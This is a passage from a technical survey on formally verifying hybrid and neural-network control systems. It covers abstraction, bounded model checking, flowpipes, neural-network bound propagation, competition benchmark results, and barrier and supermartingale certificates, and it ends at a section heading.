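The robot results are almost exact. For anaesthesia, the average probability could be anywhere from 0.34 to 1, so we can conclude little about how well the controller works. The seven-variable vehicle took about 31 hours of computation, and its lower bound is 0 because no grid cell lies entirely inside the target, which means the abstract model can never confirm that the vehicle has arrived. Doubling the number of pieces per variable would multiply the number of cells by 128.

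Time and memory also become a problem well before seven variables. IMPaCT, another interval-based tool, needed about 50 minutes for a three-variable vehicle model with 7,938 cells and 30 possible inputs, and the transition probabilities took up 7.4 gigabytes.

SySCoRe did much better on the seven-variable building, where the task is to keep one room within half a degree of 20 °C for six steps. It finished in 71 seconds and guaranteed a 0.973 probability of success from the best starting states. The comparison isn't exact, because Abate and colleagues report confusion across implementations over which equations are correct for this benchmark. But SySCoRe probably did better mainly because it reduces the model to two variables before dividing it into nine million cells.

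This reduction relies on a looser kind of simulation relation, in which the outputs of the two models only have to stay close to each other. Girard, Julius and Pappas developed these approximate simulation relations for hybrid systems, and SySCoRe uses a probabilistic version. For the four-variable building, the temperatures in the original and simplified models differ by at most 0.122 degrees, except with a probability of at most 0.0054 per step. A controller that keeps the simplified model within 0.378 degrees of 20 °C therefore keeps the original within half a degree, apart from that small probability. The error does not grow linearly with the number of steps. Lengthening the horizon for the seven-variable building reduced the guaranteed probability only to 0.962 and then 0.954.

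### Replacing a learned component with a contract

The same idea lets engineers replace a neural network in a control loop with a contract, which specifies the possible outputs for each range of inputs. They then analyse the loop as if any output allowed by the contract could occur.

In the tank example, the next level is x + u − 3, where u is the network's output. A contract that only keeps u between 0 and 4 is too weak, since it allows the pump to stay off until the tank is empty. A better contract keeps u between 0 and 3 when the level is at least 14 cm, and between 3 and 4 when it is at most 14 cm. A level of 14 cm or more then never rises and falls by at most 3 cm in one step, while a level of 14 cm or less never falls and rises by at most 1 cm. A level that starts between 11 and 20 cm therefore stays in that range forever.

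Checking that the network satisfies the contract requires reasoning about only a single pass through the network. This check is decidable for ReLU networks, and it is the only one engineers need to repeat if they retrain the network.

The contract is less precise than the real network. The network steers the level towards 14 cm, but the contract also permits a controller that makes it cycle through 14.1, 11.1, 12.1 and 13.1 cm forever. The level in the real tank therefore settles down, but this can't be proved from the contract.

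A component that estimates the level from camera images is harder to handle. If its estimate is always within 0.5 cm of the true level, the analysis is easy, and a level between 12 and 20 cm moves to between 12.75 and 17.25 cm after one second. But nobody has a mathematical description of all the possible images of a tank at 14 cm, so the contract can't be checked against a formula, and the evidence for it has to come from data.

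*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes (2026)* gives procedures for building interval models from samples when the system's law is unknown. For nonlinear systems, the procedures require a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the law's output can change with its input. In the tank example this limit is 0.5 for the network, so a sample of u = 3 at 14 cm implies that u is between 2.5 and 3.5 at 15 cm. The model must allow every transition consistent with such limits, including those that never occurred in the samples, which loosens its bounds. Samples alone can't establish the limit, because a network's output may jump between two neighbouring samples.

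## What can be proved within a bounded time?

An abstract model that covers unlimited time is often too coarse to prove anything. If a requirement concerns only the next thirty jumps or the next five seconds, a tool can follow all runs of the original model up to that bound. This gives exact answers for linear hybrid automata with a limited number of jumps, but for differential equations and neural networks it gives enclosures that tend to widen as the computation goes on.

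### One path, one linear program

Bounded model checking tests whether a system can reach a bad state within a fixed number of jumps. For a linear hybrid automaton, we can check each path through the modes separately. Once we fix the path, the only unknowns are the dwell times (how long the automaton stays in each mode) and the values of the variables at each jump, and linear inequalities relate these unknowns.

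Suppose we want to know whether the water tank from the first section, which starts at 12 cm, can be at 27 cm or more at the end of its first valve delay. The path consists of the modes "Filling" and "Filling, valve turning". Let t₁ and t₂ be the dwell times in these modes, and x₁ and x₂ the levels at the end of each. A suitable run exists exactly when these constraints have a solution:

- t₁ ≤ x₁ − 12 ≤ 3t₁ and x₁ = 20
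- t₂ ≤ x₂ − x₁ ≤ 3t₂ and t₂ = 2
- x₂ ≥ 27

The constraints have no solution, because x₂ can't exceed 20 + 3 · 2 = 26. If we ask about 25 cm instead, one solution is t₁ = 4, x₁ = 20, t₂ = 2 and x₂ = 25, which describes a run an engineer can replay.

Reachability within k jumps is decidable because an automaton has finitely many paths with at most k jumps, and an algorithm can check each path by solving a linear program in polynomial time. A time limit alone doesn't guarantee decidability, as an earlier section showed.

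The number of paths is the main obstacle. If every mode has two outgoing jumps, there are about a billion paths of 30 jumps. Some tools encode all the paths in one large formula. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Bu, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) describes BACH, a tool that checks the paths one at a time and so needs little memory. It looks for a path to a bad mode in the graph and solves the linear program for that path. If there is no solution, BACH finds the segment that makes the path impossible and uses it to guide the rest of the search. Sometimes the impossible segments rule out paths of every length, which proves safety without a bound.

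Bu and colleagues' report covers the ARCH-COMP category for linear hybrid automata, which the competition calls piecewise-constant dynamics. The bound was 30 jumps for ten of the eleven systems and 20 for the other. BACH settled all 66 instances, the slowest in 38 seconds. The table gives times in seconds for some of the safe instances, with the number of jumps in brackets if a tool covered fewer than 30.

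| System | Variables | Modes | BACH | SAT-Reach | XSpeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon of 5 cars | 5 | 32 | 0.33 | 275 (3) | 276 (2) |
| Robot with 5 sensors | 21 | about 25,000 | 0.48 | 718 (15) | 556 (11) |
| Navigation in 4 dimensions | 5 | 81 | 38 | 346 (15) | 500 (15) |
| Reactor with 10 rods | 11 | 649,539 | 0.68 | 3.2 | – |
| Clock synchronization | 13 | 4,194,304 | 0.10 | – | – |

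SAT-Reach and XSpeed are slower partly because they also handle linear differential equations. They can't express a range of rates directly, so their developers replaced each range with an unknown constant rate. If that rate stays the same for the whole run, the changed model excludes runs in which the rate differs between two visits to a mode, so a verdict of "safe" doesn't cover those runs.

In the platoon, the distance between a car and the car ahead changes by at most 1 per time unit while the car cruises, and the car may cruise only while the distance is at least 1. When the car drops back, the distance changes at a rate between ε − 1 and ε + 1, where ε is a design parameter. With ε = 0.9, the distance can still shrink by 0.1 per time unit, and BACH takes 0.13 seconds to find a collision among eight cars. With ε = 2, BACH takes 1.08 seconds to rule out a collision within 30 jumps. This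 result doesn't cover longer runs, but they can't lead to a collision either, because the distance now grows whenever the car drops back and so can never fall below 1.

A bounded check can also establish what happens over unbounded time if the system's behavior eventually repeats. One benchmark models departures at 21 stations of the Dutch railway network, where each departure waits for the latest of several earlier ones. From the 26th round on, the differences between departure times repeat every five rounds, so checking up to round 30 covers every later round. BACH took 0.4 to 7.3 seconds on each of four questions about these differences.

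### Flowpipes for linear differential equations

This method doesn't carry over to linear differential equations, because exponentials then connect the dwell times to the values. Tools instead compute a flowpipe, a sequence of sets that together enclose all states reachable over a stretch of time. For ẋ = Ax + Bu, they divide time into steps of length δ and use the recurrence

Ωₖ₊₁ = e^(Aδ) Ωₖ ⊕ V.

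The matrix exponential e^(Aδ) moves each state to where it would be δ later without any input. The set V covers everything the input can add during one step, and ⊕ adds every point of one set to every point of the other. The first set, Ω₀, must cover all states reachable during the first step, not just the initial states. Each Ωₖ then covers the states reachable from time kδ to (k + 1)δ.

For example, suppose a tank's level x follows ẋ = −0.2x + u, where the inflow u varies between 0 and 1 cm/s and the level starts between 10 and 11 cm. With a step of one second, the matrix exponential is e^(−0.2), about 0.819, and V is the interval from 0 to 0.906. During the first second, the level is between 8.19 and 11 cm. Multiplying by 0.819 and adding V gives 6.70 to 9.91 cm for the next second, and 5.49 to 9.02 cm for the one after. The width of the interval approaches 5 cm, where the leak shrinks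 old differences as fast as the inflow creates new ones.

With several variables, the shape of the sets matters. Suppose the state rotates by 45 degrees per step, and a tool stores each set as a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the box starts as a square, each step needs a new box √2 times as wide to enclose the rotated one. After a full turn of eight steps, every actual state is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide.

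A zonotope avoids this wrapping effect. It is the set of all points c + a₁g₁ + … + aₘgₘ, where c is the centre, the g's are fixed vectors and each coefficient ranges from −1 to 1. A tool rotates a zonotope by rotating c and each g, and adds two zonotopes by adding their centres and joining their lists of vectors. Both operations are exact, but the list grows with every step, so the tool eventually has to replace many vectors with a few, which adds some error.

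If the requirement concerns a single quantity, the tool only needs to compute how far each set extends in one direction. The support function of a set gives this extent for every direction. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) includes results for a model of heat spreading through a block, with one variable per grid point, where the task is to bound the temperature at the centre over 40 time units. The tool CORA does this for 125,000 variables in about 20 minutes, whereas the grid abstractions of the previous section struggled with seven. Neither CORA nor the other participant, JuliaReach, has a result for a million variables, where storing every entry of the matrix would take eight terabytes.

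### Taylor models for nonlinear equations

A matrix exponential doesn't solve nonlinear differential equations, so many tools use Taylor models. A Taylor model is a polynomial in time and the initial values, plus an interval guaranteed to contain the error.

Suppose a tank's level starts at 1 and falls according to ẋ = −x. Over the first 0.1 time units, the level is close to 1 − t, and JuliaReach starts with a trial interval of −0.01 to 0.01 for the error. It substitutes 1 − t plus this error into the law and integrates. The result is 1 − t + t²/2, give or take 0.001, so it differs from 1 − t by between −0.001 and 0.006. This range lies inside the trial interval, so a fixed-point theorem guarantees that the true error lies within the range too. Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that if the check fails, JuliaReach enlarges the interval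 or shortens the time step and repeats the check.

### Guard crossings and growing errors

Jumps complicate flowpipes because different states reach a guard at different times, so several consecutive sets overlap it. A tool can follow each overlap separately, which multiplies the number of sets at every crossing. It can instead enclose all the overlaps in one set, which adds states the system can't reach.

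In a benchmark from Geretti and colleagues, a spacecraft approaches a station and may abort at any time between minutes 120 and 150. After aborting, it drifts without thrust and must not hit the station. Ariadne follows the overlaps separately and can't recombine them, and it produced so many overlaps that it never finished. In another benchmark, runs of a predator-prey model pass so close to a circular guard that some cross it twice and others at least four times.

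The next table lists computation times in seconds for five nonlinear systems. A dash means that the tool has no result.

| System | Variables | Horizon | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in traffic | 10 | one recorded manoeuvre | – | 152 | 573 | 32 |
| Coupled oscillators | 5 | 7 | – | 571 | 1,028 | 0.4 |
| Enzyme model, widest start | 7 | 20 | 299 | 248 | 1,820 | 0.9 |
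| Predator and prey | 2 | 3.64 | 81 | 9.6 | 21 | 1.6 |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | 200 min | – | 37 | 141 | 61 |

The times aren't always for the same problem. In the traffic benchmark, disturbances to the car's steering and acceleration can vary over time, but JuliaReach can only treat them as unknown constants. Its proof therefore doesn't cover a disturbance that pushes the car first one way and then the other.

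Errors can compound even without jumps. An approximation of a nonlinear law is less accurate over a larger set, and a less accurate approximation produces a larger set at the next step. For the coupled oscillators, CORA's developers had to split the initial states into 13 smaller sets and insert two artificial guards to shrink the enclosure, which would otherwise have grown uncontrollably.

The enzyme model shows how much the size of the initial set matters. The benchmark starts the model from three boxes of different sizes. For each box, the table gives the width of one variable's range at the start and in each tool's enclosure after 20 time units.

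| Width at start | Ariadne | CORA | DynIbex | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.042 | 0.40 | 0.019 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 2.07 | 0.031 |

JuliaReach's final enclosure is always much narrower than the initial range, so nearby states of the real system must move closer together. DynIbex's enclosure also shrinks when it starts from the smallest box, but when it starts from the largest, it ends up ten times as wide as it began, and nearly all of that width is error.

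Smaller steps reduce the error but take more computing time. One benchmark models three chemicals whose concentrations always add up to 1, because their rates of change cancel. In the hardest case, the flowpipe tools had to keep the computed sum within a range of width 10⁻⁵ over 40 seconds of the reaction. This took them between about 26,000 and 320,000 steps, and up to 107 minutes. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover mentioned earlier, took 0.2 seconds to prove that the sum never changes, by adding the three rates symbolically.

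### Why neural loops need the link between state and input

A controller's output depends on the state it corrects. An analysis that loses this dependence can make a good controller look unstable.

Suppose x starts between 1 and 2 and the next state is x − 0.5 · ReLU(x). Since x is positive, ReLU(x) equals x, so each step halves x. The true range is 0.5 to 1 after one step and 0.25 to 0.5 after two, with widths of 0.5 and 0.25.

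Plain interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x in x − 0.5 · ReLU(x) as unrelated. If x is between 1 and 2, then 0.5 · ReLU(x) is between 0.5 and 1, so the computed result ranges from 1 − 1 = 0 to 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, a width of 1.5. The next step gives −0.75 to 1.5, a width of 2.25. After ten steps the computed interval is 8.25 wide, while the true width is about 0.001.

A zonotope keeps the dependence between x and ReLU(x). If x = 1.5 + 0.5a, with a between −1 and 1, then 0.5 · ReLU(x) = 0.75 + 0.25a with the same a. The difference x − 0.5 · ReLU(x) is also 0.75 + 0.25a, which ranges exactly from 0.5 to 1.

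This is harder when the ReLU's input can have either sign. If x is between −1 and 2, ReLU(x) isn't linear, but it lies between the lines x and (2/3)(x + 1). The next state, x − 0.5 ReLU(x), is therefore between (2/3)x − 1/3 and 0.5x. Over the whole range, these bounds give the exact answer, −1 to 1, whereas intervals give −2 to 2.

Linear bound propagation applies this idea to an entire network. It starts from an output and replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with whichever of its two lines gives a valid bound. It then substitutes the formulas for the previous layer and repeats the process back to the inputs. This gives two linear functions of the inputs that bound the output from below and above.

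The lower line can be any λx with λ between 0 and 1, not only x. In the example, λ = 0 would raise the upper end of the range from 1 to 2. The α-CROWN method looks for good slopes by gradient ascent, the same kind of search that trains networks.

### How the tools combine network and plant

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks with neural-network controllers. One of the tools, CROWN-Reach, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant. At each control step, a Taylor model describes the plant's state as a polynomial in the initial state plus an error interval. CROWN-Reach substitutes this polynomial into the network's linear bounds, so the control input also becomes a function of the initial state. It then computes the plant's motion up to the next control step with Flow*, a library for Taylor models.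 Because the state and the input remain linked, a correction by the controller can cancel a deviation in the calculation.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can describe curved sets because they allow products and powers of the coefficients. JuliaReach uses ordinary zonotopes for the network and Taylor models for the plant. The fourth tool, immrax, builds a larger system whose variables describe bounds on the original variables, and a single run of this larger system encloses all runs of the original.

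NNV, another tool for neural control loops, did not take part in 2026. It uses star sets, which are like zonotopes except that any linear inequalities can constrain the coefficients. Star sets can represent the effect of a ReLU exactly. If the ReLU's input can have either sign, NNV splits the set in two, adds the inequality "input ≥ 0" to one part and "input ≤ 0" to the other, and sets the output to zero in the second part. Each ReLU can double the number of sets, so NNV also has a faster, approximate version.

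If an enclosure is too wide, the tools can split the initial states into smaller sets and analyse each one separately. For a quadrotor with six uncertain initial values, CROWN-Reach used 1,024 such sets.

### Results for neural-network controllers

The 12 benchmarks contain 23 instances. CROWN-Reach proved or refuted 21 of them, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15, while immrax reported on six. To refute an instance, CORA uses random simulation to look for a bad run, then encloses that run rigorously so that rounding errors can't produce a false alarm.

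The table gives the time in seconds each tool took to prove the requirement. A 3 × 64 network has three hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and a dash means the tool found no proof.

| Task | Variables | Network | Horizon | Passes | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Car parking at a target | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 50 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
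| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 30 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Robot, standard training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 30 | 412 | 135 | – |
| Robot, robust training | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 30 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 50 | 33 | 3,466 | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | 40 | – | – | – |

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes. The lead car starts 79 to 100 metres ahead at about 32 m/s, and the following car starts at about 30 m/s. Every 0.1 seconds, a network with five layers of 20 neurons takes five inputs, including the distance and the relative speed, and sets the following car's acceleration. The distance between the cars must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the start.

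All four tools prove this over a five-second horizon, and immrax takes only 0.12 seconds to do so. But the lead car is still moving at about 23 m/s at the end of that horizon, according to the benchmark's equations, so the proof doesn't cover the rest of the braking manoeuvre.

The two robot controllers have the same architecture, and both must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The developers trained the robust one on whole sets of states instead of single points. CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the other, and JuliaReach could verify only the robust one. If an engineer can still choose how to train the controller, the training method may matter more than the verification tool.

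Some of the tools' proofs cover much less than the benchmark requires. JuliaReach couldn't verify the quadrotor with initial positions and velocities between −0.4 and 0.4. It succeeded between −0.004 and 0.004, but this covers only a trillionth of the original volume. CORA verified a controller that balances a pole on a cart after shrinking the initial range of each of the four variables to 40 percent, which leaves about 2.6 percent of the volume. This controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a ten-second run takes 500 passes through the network, and each pass can add error. The docking problem has remained unsolved because the spacecraft's speed limit depends on its distance from the target, which makes the requirement itself nonlinear.

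The controller's timing can also change the answer. In most of the benchmarks, the network reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output between readings, but immrax assumes that it responds continuously. For a pendulum that must swing into a safe range within half a second, the other three tools prove that the controller succeeds, while immrax finds a run that fails. Each answer is correct for the model that the tool used. A second difference, in attitude control, is harder to interpret because Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result as a refutation in their table but describe it as a proof in their text.

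### VerticalCAS

VerticalCAS advises pilots how to avoid a collision by climbing or descending. Every second, it issues one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "climb at least at this rate". It consists of nine neural networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. Its inputs are the other aircraft's relative altitude, the pilot's own climb rate and the time until the two aircraft meet horizontally. The network scores each advisory, and VerticalCAS issues the one with the highest score.

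In the benchmark, the pilot's aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet above the other and is descending. It must stay more than 100 feet away vertically for ten seconds, whichever permitted acceleration the pilot chooses at each step. Following every choice takes a lot of computation, so the tools assume the pilot follows one of two fixed strategies, always choosing the middle acceleration or always choosing the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

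| Initial descent (ft/s) | Middle acceleration | Towards the other aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

CORA and CROWN-Reach both get these results in less than half a second each. The unsafe verdicts also hold for the full problem, since they use accelerations that the pilot is allowed to choose. The safe verdicts don't, because even at 19.5 ft/s, a pilot who mixes the two strategies could receive different advisories and follow a path that neither analysis covers.

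### Single networks and the distance to real perception

Without the loop, tools can handle much larger networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in verifying single passes through a network. A typical question is whether a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with a search that splits difficult cases. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track. Vibecheck, which two developers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

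The largest network in the competition is VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, compared with about 1,800 in the cruise-control network. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of VGG16's properties, which cover input changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

Networks can be hard to verify for reasons other than size. Six of the competition's image classifiers were trained with a method designed to make verification easier, yet α,β-CROWN settled only 38 of their 60 instances, which were chosen to cover a range of difficulty. For three traffic-sign classifiers, it found counterexamples in 36 of 45 instances, and no tool proved robustness in any of the 45.

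A tool can also be wrong even if its algorithm is sound. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. Rounding causes further disagreements. On 50 questions about a cruise controller, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and Vibecheck 17 counterexamples, so they gave opposite answers to at least one question. Neither lost points, because the rules accept a counterexample that misses the exact condition by up to 0.0001 but don't count it as evidence against another tool's proof.

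The competition's versions of modern perception networks are much smaller than the originals. Its object detector is a YOLOv2 model with a much smaller backbone and an input of 52 × 52 pixels, compared with the usual 416 × 416. α,β-CROWN verified 66 of the detector's 72 instances. The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, while ViT-Base, a standard model from 2020, has 12 layers and about 86 million. The two small transformers classify about 60 percent of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN verified 123 of their 200 instances, which allow each colour value to change by at most 1/255. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200. However, the α,β-CROWN team, which designed this benchmark, had removed most instances with counterexamples, so the test was unlikely to expose a tool that wrongly answers "safe".

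The networks in the control-loop benchmarks have at most a thousand neurons, five hidden layers and 12 inputs. A network that steers by camera would have thousands of inputs, and the image would change at every step. Proving that VGG16 tolerates small changes to one photograph is therefore still far from proving that a car relying on such a network keeps its distance for five seconds.

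## Can safety for all time be proved without computing the reachable states?

For many systems, safety for all time can be proved with a certificate, which is a function or a set of states with a few properties that a computer can check. Together, these properties imply that no run ever reaches a bad state, so the proof doesn't have to follow the system's motion. Flowpipe tools follow every possible motion, so covering a longer time takes more computation and accumulates more error.

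The simplest certificate is an inductive invariant, a set that contains every initial state and no bad state, and that no flow or jump can leave. The water tank from the first section has one, with a condition for each mode:

| Mode | Condition on the level x and timer c |
|---|---|
| Filling | 2 ≤ x ≤ 20 |
| Filling, valve turning | 20 + c ≤ x ≤ 20 + 3c |
| Draining | 10 ≤ x ≤ 26 |
| Draining, valve turning | 10 − 4c ≤ x ≤ 10 − 2c |

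The tank starts in Filling at 12 cm, which satisfies the first condition. When the level reaches 20 cm, c becomes 0 and the second condition holds. That condition stays true while the valve turns, because x rises by 1 to 3 cm for every second on the timer. When c reaches 2, the level is between 22 and 26 cm, as the condition for Draining requires. The other half of the cycle works the same way. These checks cover any number of cycles, and no condition allows a level below 2 cm or above 26 cm.

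An invariant may also contain states that the system never reaches. If we replace 26 with 30 in the condition for Draining, every check still succeeds and the tank is still safe.

### Barrier certificates

For differential equations, it is convenient to describe the invariant as the set where some function B is at most 0. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie proposed such functions, called barrier certificates, for hybrid systems in 2004. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, state the conditions for a system ẋ = f(x):

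- B(x) ≤ 0 at every initial state
- B(x) > 0 at every bad state
- ∇B(x) · f(x) < 0 wherever B(x) = 0

The expression in the third condition is the rate at which B changes as the system moves. The system cannot get from an initial state to a bad one, because B would have to rise through 0 on the way, and B is falling whenever it is 0.

Suppose x follows ẋ = −x and starts with |x| ≤ 1, and every state with x ≥ 2 is bad. The function B(x) = x² − 2 is a barrier certificate. B is at most −1 at the start and at least 2 in the bad states. Its rate of change is 2x · (−x) = −2x², which is −4 where B = 0, so B cannot rise above 0. This proves the system safe for all time without solving the differential equation. The same certificate works for ẋ = −x³, or for any other law under which x moves inward at √2 and −√2.

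The inequality in the third condition must be strict. Suppose x starts at −1 and rises at rate 1, and x ≥ 1 is bad. The function x³ has the right signs in the initial and bad states, and its rate of change, 3x², is 0 at x = 0. If "at most 0" were enough, x³ would certify as safe a system that reaches a bad state after two time units.

For a system that moves in discrete steps, the third condition becomes B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) for every state x. For the tank whose pump is controlled by a small neural network, we can use B(x) = (x − 14)² − 36, which is positive when the level is below 8 cm or above 20 cm. Between 12 and 20 cm, each step halves the distance to 14 cm. Below 12 cm the level rises by 1 cm, and above 20 cm it falls by 3 cm, so the distance shrinks there too. B therefore never increases, so a level that starts between 8 and 20 cm is in that range at every later control step.

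A hybrid automaton can have a different function for each mode. Each function must meet the conditions above in its own mode. Also, if a jump from mode q to mode r can change x to x′, and B_q(x) ≤ 0, then B_r(x′) ≤ 0 must hold.

For example, suppose the system ẋ = −x jumps to a second mode with the same equation when x is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the jump doubles x. Then x can be 1.6 after the jump, so x² − 2 fails for the second mode because 1.6² − 2 is positive. But x² − 3 works, since 1.6² is 2.56 and every bad state has x² ≥ 4.

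### Searching for a certificate

If B and the rates are polynomials, an algorithm can always check the conditions, by Tarski's theorem, but this is slow with many variables. Tools often look for sums of squares instead, which a solver can search for efficiently. For example, x² + 2 is always positive because it is a square plus a positive number.

*Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate* (Ren and Zhao, 2026) replaces the third condition with one that is easier to handle. It requires a polynomial λ such that subtracting λB from the rate of change of B gives a negative value everywhere in the state space. Where B is 0, λB is also 0, so the original condition follows. In the example, λ = −1 gives −2x² + (x² − 2) = −(x² + 2), which is negative everywhere.

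Searching for both B and λ involves their product and is NP-hard. Given B, only λ and some similar multipliers are unknown, and the search becomes a convex problem that solvers handle well. A good guess for B is therefore useful even without justification.

### Why every scheme misses some safe systems

Every sound scheme whose certificates an algorithm can check misses some safe linear hybrid automata, whether the certificates are polynomials, neural networks or formal proofs. A certificate is a finite text, so a program could go through all texts in order of length and check each one. If every safe automaton had a certificate, the program would eventually find one for any safe automaton and halt. That would make safety semi-decidable and therefore reachability decidable, which is impossible.

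The set of reachable states is an invariant of every safe automaton. But an invariant is useful only if it has a finite description that an algorithm can check, and in any given scheme for writing such descriptions, some safe automata have no invariant with one.

We can even construct an automaton that a given sound scheme misses. The construction uses a two-counter program that goes through all possible certificates and halts if one of them certifies the automaton that simulates the program itself. Kleene's recursion theorem allows a program to use its own code in this way. If the program halted, the scheme would have certified an automaton that reaches its STOP mode, so the scheme would be unsound. The program therefore runs forever, which means that the automaton is safe but has no certificate. We could add a rule that accepts this automaton, but the extended scheme would miss another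 one.

### Neural certificates

A neural network can serve as the function B. Abate describes a loop between a learner and a verifier. The learner trains a network on sample states, with a penalty wherever the network violates one of the conditions. The verifier, a solver for formulas about real numbers, looks for any state where the network violates a condition. If it finds one, the loop adds that state to the samples and resumes training. If it proves there is none, the network is a certificate.

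Take ẋ = −x again, with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − b = |x| − b, where b is the only trainable parameter. Suppose the samples are 0 and 0.5 from the initial states and 2 and 3 from the bad ones. Training might stop at b = 0.8, which fits all four samples. The solver then finds the initial state x = 1, where the function is 0.2 instead of at most 0. With 1 added to the samples, training might next give b = 1.5. This passes, since |x| decreases at rate 1.5 when |x| = 1.5.

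Training doesn't have to be reliable, because the proof depends only on the final check. That check can take a lot of computation, though, and the loop may never end, even for a safe system. FOSSIL, a tool by Abate and others, uses this loop for several kinds of certificate and can train a controller along with its certificate.

### Supermartingales and the probability of failure

In a stochastic system, a bad state may be reachable but unlikely to be reached. The certificate for this case is a supermartingale, a function V whose expected value after the next step is never above its present value. If V is also never negative and is at least 1 in every bad state, the probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most V's initial value. For example, if V started at 0.2 and had a 0.3 probability of reaching 1, its expected value would rise to at least 0.3, which a supermartingale doesn't allow.

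The pump from the section on probabilities overflows with probability 0.02 each hour, keeps running with probability 0.9 and otherwise shuts down. Let V be 1 after an overflow, 0 after a shutdown and 0.2 while the pump runs. If the pump is running now, the expected value of V an hour later is 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.2, so the probability that it ever overflows is at most 0.2, which is also the exact probability.

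A supermartingale can give a useful bound when following all paths step by step does not. One example is the random walk from the same section, which moves up with probability 2/3 and down with probability 1/3. The step-by-step upper bound on its probability of reaching 0 never fell below 1. The function V(n) = 2⁻ⁿ is a supermartingale for this walk, because (2/3) · 2⁻ⁿ⁻¹ + (1/3) · 2⁻ⁿ⁺¹ = 2⁻ⁿ. A walk that starts at 1 therefore reaches 0 with probability at most 1/2, and one that starts at 10 does so with probability below 0.001.

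If Gaussian noise disturbs every step, the system usually reaches the bad states eventually, so the bound for unlimited time is useless. We can instead let the expected value of V rise by up to c per step, which bounds the probability of reaching the bad states within N steps by V(start) + cN.

Suppose the tank with the neural pump starts at 14 cm, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cm disturbs each step, and the level must stay between 12 and 20 cm for 60 seconds. With V(x) = (x − 14)²/4, c is 0.0025 and the bound on the probability of failure is 0.15. The true probability is practically zero, since the level typically stays within a few tenths of a centimetre of 14 cm. The bound is correct but depends heavily on V, and a function that grows exponentially would give a much tighter one.

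Abate cites a 2025 proof that suitable supermartingales exist for certain requirements. This is consistent with the argument about incomplete schemes, because the exact probability of failure, as a function of the starting state, is itself a supermartingale but may be impossible to write down.

### VeriLHyS

Engineers often need more than safety. They may want to know that a robot keeps returning to its charger, or that a spacecraft eventually enters its final mode and stays there. Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express such requirements. *VeriLHyS* (Battista, Tonetta and Zampedri, TACAS 2026) describes a tool that proves LTL properties of hybrid automata with linear or polynomial differential equations.

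VeriLHyS builds a coarse finite abstraction and uses certificates to rule out some of its spurious runs. For example, if a single abstract state covers a draining tank, the abstract model can stay in that state forever. But if the level falls by 3 cm every second, the level is a certificate that the tank can't drain forever, and VeriLHyS adds this fact as an LTL constraint. Barrier certificates provide constraints about regions that the system can't enter. Flowpipes from CORA show which regions follow which over a limited time. The model checker nuXmv then tests whether the abstraction and the constraints together imply the requirement. The tool returns only "True" or "Unknown".

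Battista and colleagues report on ten families of benchmarks. The table gives run times for some of the successful proofs, and its last column shows how many regions the user had to supply by hand.

| System | Variables | Modes | Time | Regions by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 2 | 1 | 13 s | 0 |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 4 | 1 to 3 | 11 to 18 s | 0 |
| Vehicle drivetrain | 10 | 4 | 100 to 117 s | 0 |
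| Overtaking car, all three requirements | 4 | 3 | 151 s | 0 |
| Nonlinear circular motion | 2 | 1 | 178 to 428 s | 11 |
| Navigation | 4 | 25 | 6.8 h | 14 |

The results depend heavily on the regions. VeriLHyS returns "Unknown" for the circular system after about 11 seconds without its 11 hand-made regions. For the overtaking car, it proves one requirement in 27 seconds but proves the other two only after adding regions that show where jumps can lead. On the navigation system, the final model checking takes nearly all the time, with 222 constraints over 37 regions.

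Battista and colleagues deliberately report only successful cases, so we can't infer from these results how often the tool succeeds. They write that the tool proved every requirement they list, but their detailed results include a proof of only one of the two requirements for the nonlinear version of a multilayer controller.

### A deductive proof for a neural car

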